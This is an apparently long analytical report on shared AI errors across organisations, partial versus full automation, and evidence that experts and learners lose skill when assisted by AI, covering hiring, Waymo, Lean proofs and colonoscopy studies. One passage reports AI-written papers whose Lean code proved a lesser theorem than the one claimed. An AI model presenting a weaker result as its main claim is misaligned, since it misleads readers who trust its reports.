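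They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a randomly chosen ranking, a given candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm has its own random ranking, the same candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, so the chance is one third in both cases. An algorithm with a known bias against some group would change the calculation, but several algorithms without such an extreme bias can also leave a whole group jobless through an unlucky combination of rankings.

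Applicants may even benefit on average. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms, a fixed number of openings and applicants who prefer some firms to others. When firms share an algorithm, an applicant who scores high enough gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who gets a job gets their favourite. When firms evaluate people independently, successful applicants often have offers only from firms they like less.

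Firms that share an algorithm, however, hire weaker applicants. When many firms evaluate applicants independently, an applicant needs only one good enough score to get a job, so strong applicants almost always get one and weaker applicants rarely do. As the number of firms grows, nearly all the jobs go to the best applicants, provided that very large evaluation errors are rare enough. A shared algorithm gives each person one score for the whole market, so adding firms does not correct its errors. Some strong applicants are then more likely to get their favourite job but also more likely to get no job at all, so which system they prefer depends on how much risk they want to take.

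Peng and Garg also find that sending more applications helps people only when firms judge independently. Independent judgement therefore favours applicants who have the means to apply widely, which is an argument for a shared algorithm.

These results are a good answer to the claim that a shared hiring algorithm must leave more people unemployed. They are much less reassuring about safety, because the number of dangerous errors is usually not fixed in the way the number of jobs is. One hospital missing a tumour does not make another hospital more likely to find a similar one, and forty companies can all sign contracts without a liability cap. Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to lending and college admissions, where money or places are roughly fixed, but leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

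### Four routes to joint failure

Organisations can fail together without buying the same product. The table applies four routes to the legal departments from the earlier example.

| What the departments share | How they fail together | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | One checking tool overlooks the same missing liability cap in every department's contracts | A different model, or a lawyer who reads without the tool |
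| Similar training | The tools come from different developers, but none learned from contracts with a new kind of clause | New training data, or a lawyer who knows the clause |
| A supplier or cloud service | The tools are different but run in the same data centre, which shuts down | A second data centre, or staff who can work by hand |
| A misleading input | A public register wrongly lists a bankrupt supplier as solvent, and every tool relies on it | A separate source of information |

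Buying from a different developer reliably solves only the first problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, and that more accurate models do so more. These shared errors limit the benefit of combining models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI systems that write, defend and test software, cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models' programs achieved less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed.

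Everyone notices a shutdown at a shared supplier, while the other three routes can produce ordinary-looking results for months. After a shutdown, the departments can start reading contracts themselves, if they still have enough lawyers with the skill to do so.

A misleading input can make models fail together even if each one works as intended. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated financial markets in which AI agents traded on deliberately misleading information. Their synchronised mistakes raised tracking error, a measure of how poorly prices follow their target, to between five and seven times its level in a market with only random trading. Two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated failures than two weaker models from the same company, so using models from more companies did not address the main cause.

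The routes can also combine. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on American banks, argues that banks with no direct financial links can still make correlated decisions if they share model designs, training data or vendors. Contaminated data that misleads one bank's system would then probably mislead the others. This is an argument about how a crisis could spread, not evidence of how often deployed systems have failed this way.

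### If the average number of errors stays the same

Correlation by itself does not create more errors. Suppose 100 companies each rely on an AI tool that fails on 1% of days. The average is one company failure per day, whether the tools fail independently or the companies all share one tool. With a shared tool, no company has a failure on 99% of days, and all 100 have one on the other 1%. If each failure does the same harm regardless of how many others occur that day, the expected harm is the same in both cases.

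Sharing can be safer if a single failure does all the damage. Suppose each of the 100 companies holds a copy of the same confidential file, and any failure leaks it. If the companies' tools fail independently, at least one company leaks the file on 63% of days, compared with 1% of days if they share a tool.

Joint failure is worse when companies need the same outside help. Suppose emergency contract lawyers can rescue five companies a day. If companies fail independently, fewer than one failed company in a thousand goes without help, but if all 100 fail on the same day, 95 go without. Real organisations fall somewhere between these two cases, but a company that relies on outside lawyers as a backup should consider how many others might need them on the same day.

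Financial markets have a similar limit, since they can absorb only so much selling at once. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models ordinary investors who take advice from AI agents built on a few foundation models, which are general models that developers adapt to many uses. The agents' combined orders move prices, and the agents use the new prices when they next assess risk. If many agents recommend selling, the fall in prices can lead them to recommend more selling. Correlation here also changes the total harm, because one client's sale makes the next client's position look riskier.

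People also lose the chance to turn to an organisation that has not made the mistake. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of sound borrowers. All five would reject one sound borrower in 100,000 if their errors were independent, but one in ten if their errors were identical. The average sound borrower receives half a wrongful rejection in both cases. If the lenders have a fixed amount to lend, Hedden and Raghavan's argument applies and somebody else gets the money. It does not apply to a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital that uses the same faulty model.

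Finally, shared errors remove the disagreement that often alerts people to a mistake. If a buyer's tool accepts a clause that the seller's tool flags, someone will probably read it, but if both sides use the same tool and it misses a problem, neither has a reason to look. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan also warn that the losses in their model could continue at a low level without anyone noticing, because no sudden crisis would draw attention to them.

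Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to find, because investigators can trace every outcome to one ranking instead of examining many firms' separate decisions. They also suggest combining many algorithms into one. In their hiring simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' independent estimates chose better candidates than the firms did separately, though they doubt anyone could collect all those estimates in practice. Audits work well for errors investigators know to look for, such as bias against a particular group. Disagreement between organisations can also expose errors nobody thought to test for, but users of a combined algorithm would get that warning only if they could see where its parts disagreed.

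The objection Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling also concerns what people fail to discover. They prove that if everyone picks whichever option looks best so far, a population that shares all its information is more likely to miss the best option in the long run than one split into separate groups. When information is shared, a few unlucky early results can put everyone off a good option, whereas one of the separate groups may keep trying it. A shared system can avoid this by deliberately testing options that look second best, as many online platforms already do, but some users then get what looks like worse advice so that others get better advice later.

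## The case that partly automated work is safer, or should be automated further

The benefits of using AI can outweigh the harm from lost skills and shared errors. People who are hopeful about automation hold two different views about human overseers. In the *adaptation view*, AI assistance removes more errors than it adds, and institutions learn to deal with the rest. A hospital that took this view would keep its radiologists and change what they check. In the *full-automation view*, Bainbridge was right that overseers do badly, so the machine should do the whole job, and the hospital would stop asking radiologists to read scans.

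### How institutions adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case for adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take much longer to reorganise around an invention than engineers take to improve it. They think the delay is longest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in testing could partly reflect a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

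Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and regulators are slow to adopt complex models. The case also shows that caution can come late, since hospitals were already using the tool when it performed so badly.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the critics' case about human oversight. They argue that requiring a person to approve every AI decision removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving decisions without checking them or the organisation loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer controls that don't depend on someone reading everything, such as audits, limits on what a system may do, reversible actions, and fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state.

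In the legal department from the earlier example, the lawyer might read thirty contracts at random each month, without the tool and with enough time, instead of approving a thousand a year. The software could not send out a contract above a certain value, and a simple rule would hold back any contract without a liability cap. This arrangement still needs lawyers who can recognise a bad indemnity clause, but fewer of them, and the monthly sample gives them practice.

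Narayanan and Kapoor think employers will usually want such controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They want regulation to cover the cases where employers don't. They point to American steamboats, mines and meatpacking, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

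They also discuss social media, where this has worked badly. Companies have arguably neglected safety for years, and regulators have been slow to respond. One reason is that researchers still dispute which social harms come from recommendation algorithms, whereas a car crash is fairly easy to trace to a faulty product.

Deskilling and shared errors look more like the harms of social media than like car crashes, because neither produces a visible accident to investigate. Institutions may therefore adapt well to visible accidents and poorly to these risks. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about monoculture, which is one reason they oppose policies that would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. They compare the danger to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

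### When a lost skill does no harm

Another argument for the adaptation view is that people have lost many skills to machines without much harm, because a lost skill matters only if people can lose access to the machine. Most adults can't work out a square root by hand, but they rarely need to, because calculators are cheap, need no supplier once bought, and don't all break at once.

An AI drafting tool that runs in a supplier's data centre is easier to lose, because an outage, a contract dispute or a security order could cut off every customer on the same day.

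The argument also omits that people use a skill to notice a machine's mistakes while it is working, as well as to replace it when it stops. Nobody needs to check a calculator's square roots because they are almost always right. But suppose a contract-drafting tool is available 99.9% of the time and makes a serious error in 2% of contracts. In a thousand contracts, about one would arrive during an outage and about twenty would contain a serious error. Unless something else caught those errors, most of the harm from a lawyer's lost skill would come while the tool was working. Reliable access is enough only if the tool is also very accurate, or if somebody or something else can find its errors.

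### When a person makes the machine worse

The case for full automation starts from evidence that people and AI working together do worse, on average, than whichever of the two is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination fell short of the better one alone by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23).

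The same experiments also support the adaptation view. People working with AI did better than people working alone, with an effect size of +0.64. That figure is most relevant to a hospital that now relies on doctors alone, while the −0.23 matters more to one that could use either the AI or the doctors alone.

Combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better at the task than the AI, and reduced it when the AI was better. MIT Sloan, the business school where the three researchers work, also lists creating content among the tasks where combinations are most likely to succeed.

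Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. A person who reviews its answers corrects a share c of the wrong ones, but also spoils a share f of the right ones. The share of cases that end up wrong is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The table assumes that the person corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers.

| Wrong answers from the AI alone | Wrong answers after the person's review |
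|---|---|
| 20% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 4% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 2.5% |

A reviewer who removes nearly a third of the errors from a mediocre AI system more than doubles the errors of an excellent one. As AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that they can mistakenly change.

This argument for removing people is weaker than it looks. It is based on the total number of errors, but a person who catches the few disastrous ones may be worth having even if that total rises. It also depends on the person's false alarms leading to wrong answers, and a lawyer who wrongly doubts a clause may just spend ten minutes rereading it. The argument is strongest against letting people overrule a very accurate system on their own judgment, as they often could in such experiments.

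Vaccaro and colleagues' averages are also out of date. They cover studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has improved enormously since. The pattern they found would suggest that AI alone now beats humans and AI together on more tasks than it did then, but the old averages cannot show how many. Newer evidence from medicine favours assistance over unaided work. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, AI-supported mammography screening found more cancers than standard double reading, but the trial did not test AI without a radiologist.

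### Why Google's car project gave up on supervised driving

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, tried partly automated driving, abandoned it and then built fully automated cars. In the autumn of 2012, the project lent cars to employees for the freeway part of their commute. They drove onto the freeway themselves and switched on the automation once they had settled into a lane. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), they had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew that a camera was filming them. Within weeks, one of them had turned around at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone.

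In videos that Waymo showed reporters in 2017, some people testing Google's autopilot feature napped, put on makeup or played with their phones. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) dates the filmed tests to 2013 and quotes John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, on why such drivers struggle to take over: "they have lost contextual awareness". The project dropped the feature a couple of days after the napping incident. In Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Krafcik explained that better driver assistance makes people more likely to trust it too much.

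An alert would not have solved the problem. Waymo cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about three tenths of a mile in 17 seconds.

Lost skill cannot explain this, since the volunteers had driven themselves to the freeway that morning. But a few weeks of filming employees is not a controlled experiment, and Waymo benefits from the story because it sells rides without drivers. Waymo also made its choice in order to serve people who cannot drive.

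### What driverless cars have achieved

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 840 crashes avoided. It had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's crash count includes crashes that were other drivers' fault, and it raises the human figure to allow for injury crashes that people never report to the police.

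Outside researchers reached a similar result with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. For these reportable crashes, the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, though the small sample from Austin showed 4% more crashes than among human drivers. The researchers had to rely on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

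This is good evidence that a machine can drive more safely than people do on city streets. Neither study compares a machine driving alone with one that a human supervises, so we can't tell from them which is safer. But the IIHS warns that supervised systems have their own risks, including the inattention and excessive trust that Google saw.

Waymo still uses remote staff to help cars that get into difficulty, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the cars are "highly automated" but not autonomous. These staff assist when a car needs help, whereas Google's volunteers had to watch the road for an hour in case something went wrong.

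### One fault, many cities

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of freeway closed for construction near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's motor vehicle department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways on November 11. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its other markets too. The company says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

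California's order covered only California, but Waymo's cars share their software. If one misreads a road closure in Burlingame, every other Waymo may be likely to do the same, whereas a human driver's mistake there is almost no evidence about drivers in Miami. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists the five areas that had freeway service, all of which lost it: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

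Shared software should also make repairs easier, because one update can fix every car, but Waymo's update had not solved this problem. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May to update its software after problems in construction zones, which Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported. It gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

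The 82% figure cannot show whether the freeway service was safe, because Waymo's estimate for human drivers leaves out freeways. Averages over many miles are also weak evidence about a rare situation that every car in the fleet would handle badly.

The pause caused little disruption. Waymo kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and other people could still drive on the freeways. The pause also fits the adaptation view, since a regulator spotted a problem and had the power to act before anyone was hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as an industry where careful companies have done better, partly because careless ones risk losing their licences. But they reject full automation as a general solution. They expect companies to be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks from start to finish, and think this would make the work harder to understand and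 control.

### A check that needs no human skill

Mathematicians can check a machine's work without relying on an alert expert. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking. In Lean, a language for such proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI found the proof, or on how confident they sound.

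On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It was 17 million lines long. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

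The communities checked four things:

- *The statement.* Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis.
- *The code.* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
- *The match.* Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- *The proof.* Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

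*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes one set of checks on a proof with 175,187 modules, whose main theorems relied on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. Anyone can rerun the same checkers on the same file without Claude, so this overlap is less worrying than it might be with a human reviewer.

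Using several proof checkers adds redundancy, as using two lawyers does, but with much less reason to expect correlated errors. A mistake in one program is unlikely to appear in another that different people wrote independently in a different language. This redundancy is useful in practice because Lean has had a bug that affected the soundness of its checking, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions.

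The first item on the list still requires human skill. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone has to know whether it is the right statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to a passage from Xena quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, the code for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have been misled.

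### Why few jobs have such a checker

Lean can check proofs because mathematicians can write down exactly what they want to prove, and because everything relevant to the proof is inside the formal system. Most work doesn't meet both conditions. A program can easily confirm that a contract contains a liability cap, but whether the cap is high enough depends on what might go wrong with the goods, how rich the supplier is and how much risk the company wants to take. A driverless car can have a strict rule against entering closed lanes, but it still has to recognise that a row of cones means the lane is closed.

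In double-entry bookkeeping, debits must equal credits, and this narrow mechanical check lets a clerk find many slips without understanding the business. It doesn't catch fake invoices, because the books still balance when the company pays one.

Software engineers can sometimes prove that a program does what its specification requires, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that engineers now do this with AI-written code. But the specification can leave out something important. Narayanan and Kapoor add that saying exactly what you want is a surprisingly large part of the work, as anyone who has outsourced software knows. Formal proof therefore shifts the need for human skill from reading the finished code to writing the specification, which takes less time but can require just as much expertise.

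### What each view has to show

The adaptation view needs evidence that the tool will stay available, particularly when many organisations need it at once. A supplier's record of uptime in normal conditions is some evidence, but a second supplier that uses a different data centre would be better evidence. So would a day on which the legal department worked without the tool and still found errors that a manager had planted. To find errors made when the tool is working, the department also needs audits by people who can still recognise a bad clause.

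The case for full automation depends on someone being able to verify the system. When proof is impossible, a long record of results can sometimes take its place. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 0.21 per million miles. A driverless fleet with no such crashes would need to drive about 14 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. Waymo has driven far more than that, but Reimer cautions that its software and vehicles keep changing, so some of the older miles were driven by a rather different system.

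A legal department that removed its last lawyer would have no proof that the automated work was correct and no equivalent of a crash rate to measure its errors, because a missing liability cap in a contract may cause no trouble for years.

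## Whether experts lose the ability to catch errors

A company that keeps its last lawyer to check AI drafts gains little if, after years of approving them, the lawyer can no longer recognise a bad clause. Few researchers have compared experts' unaided work before and after they started using AI. In the best-known comparison, experienced doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI on some days, and on the days without it they found fewer precancerous growths than they had before.

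### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well endoscopists search is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

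In late 2021 the four clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. For a separate study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations without AI in the three months before the installation with those in the three months after it. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

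The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In procedures done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points between the two periods (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If patients in both periods were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors missed adenomas in about 39 of the 648 later patients that they would have found in the earlier period.

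Budzyń and colleagues also give the result as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of examinations that found an adenoma divided by the number that didn't. They were 226/569, or 0.40, before the AI and 145/503, or 0.29, after it, which gives a ratio of 0.73. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between doctors and for each patient's age, sex and symptoms, the ratio is 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so these differences don't explain the drop.

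Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues see this as a problem for earlier trials of such software. A trial run only after the AI was installed would have shown detection rising from 22.4% without it to 25.3% with it, even though detection had been higher than both figures before the installation. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks this criticism is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already been using AI.

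### Other explanations for the drop

The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, during the study, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the people on the waiting lists were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI, even if every doctor searched as well as before.

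The adjustment may not have removed this problem. The later patients were younger (a median of 59, compared with 62), and the model included age only as under 60 or not. The researchers also did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. Zhou expects that some differences between the two groups remain.

The doctors may also have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier schedule could have left them tired or short of time. This is plausible, but some of the extra examinations presumably replaced the suspended screening, so the total workload may have risen much less than the number of examinations. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped test this explanation.

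The drop varied widely between doctors and clinics. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates also fell furthest at the two clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues think this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell further at some clinics than others, but it is a weaker explanation for why they fell at all four, since nobody had chosen the clinics for having unusually high rates that autumn.

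Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, about four fifths as many as in the first, and another 734 with AI. Lack of practice is therefore a poor explanation, especially for people with decades of experience. Osmani also doubts that the doctors could lose a skill in three months, and wonders if they had just changed their habits.

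Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. This explanation is closer to changed habits than to forgetting, and it resembles automation bias that persists when the AI is off. The doctors could see whether the AI was on, so the researchers can't rule out that the doctors' expectations affected how hard they looked.

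To separate lost skill from reduced effort, a hospital could show these doctors colonoscopy recordings with known adenomas, without AI and with no time limit. A manager who plants an error in a contract is using the same kind of test.

Doctors in the study also showed no sign of missing more of the most dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before the AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards, and the number of cancers they found went from six to eight. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

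### The replies and the follow-up studies

Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a commentary published with it and quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "skill reallocation" instead. They suggested that doctors with a reliable detection tool might watch each frame less closely and give more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring doctors' results with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work with the AI off.

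Reallocation would help if the doctors used the spare attention well, but nobody measured how they used it. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in the same correspondence, were more worried. They cited an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on, and argued that doctors may look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. They were particularly concerned about serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer but look different from adenomas and were not counted in the Polish detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the loss might be larger for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials.

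*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a replication, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study.

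| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's last rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, although the two studies did not count the same growths.

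The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Ordinary learning could hide any loss among the inexperienced doctors, who had on average 17 more months of experience in the last phase than in the first.

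The Polish arrangement is the more realistic test for an organisation that worries about outages, because when a system fails without warning, the people who take over were using it the day before. Even if their lost skill would return after a few weeks of unaided work, the loss could still do harm during a two-day outage.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors who worked both with and without AI for three years, and found that their detection of adenomas without it did not decline. Debate since then has been about how AI affects doctors' attention while it is on. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI but only 0.7% with it. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answered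 in *Reply to Henry and East* that the groups had only 31 and 16 cancers, that these were large growths whose detection AI would hardly affect, and that the patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured.

Sánchez describes the Polish result as a "signal", not a demonstrated effect. That seems right, and the Norwegian trial, which Sánchez did not appraise, weakens the signal further. Experienced endoscopists now seem unlikely to lose skill permanently after a few months of using AI, but a temporary drop in how carefully they search is still quite possible.

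### Skills that people never learn

The Polish doctors learned to find adenomas long before they had AI, but a trainee who has AI from the first day may never learn. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats deskilling as easier to notice than never learning, because earlier assessments show what the person could do, and easier in principle to repair, by bringing back the practice. A junior lawyer who has never been able to judge an indemnity clause has no earlier score to compare with and no old skill to refresh.

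The evidence here is better, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

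The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about diagnosing faults in code, the skill a programmer needs most when checking AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned this skill by running into more errors and having to fix them alone.

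More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Experts may therefore face the same problem whenever their field changes and they have to learn something new.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the tasks |
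|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%. The twelve in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers who had no AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able. The groups are also tiny. The table suggests how a programmer might use AI and still learn, but it doesn't prove that telling the first twelve to ask more questions would have doubled their scores.

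The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would know a month later. The assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people would learn even less with AI agents, which require less thought about what to ask.

In the first of their early trials, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning. Employers who schedule practice without AI should probably check that people aren't using it.

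A larger study found a similar pattern in school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly a thousand high-school students into three groups. One group practised as usual, another had a GPT-4 chatbot that would simply give answers, and the third had a version designed to make students work on the problem themselves.

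*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that during practice, students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without AI, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The guided-tutor group did about as well as those students, but not significantly better. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have judged both tools highly successful.

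(The two 17s are different. The programmers' scores differed by 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's average about a quarter lower. The students' scores were 17% lower in relative terms.)

AI can also make people quicker to give up. Liu, Christian and Dumbalska (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, then did worse without it and abandoned more problems. This could matter for overseers, because finding a subtle error often means continuing to look after a first reading turns up nothing. But the trials measured people shortly after a brief period of help, and the effect may also fade quickly.

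There is less evidence from longer studies of checking. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Rani and colleagues in which people judged whether claims were true. The AI helped while they were using it, but over several weeks they became less accurate on new claims they judged just after using it. The experiment had no group that went without AI for the same period, so boredom or harder questions might explain the decline equally well.

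### Pilots and accountants

Researchers have to look at older kinds of automation to see what happens over years, and airline pilots are the best-studied case. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes from this work that pilots largely keep the ability to control the aircraft by hand, but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

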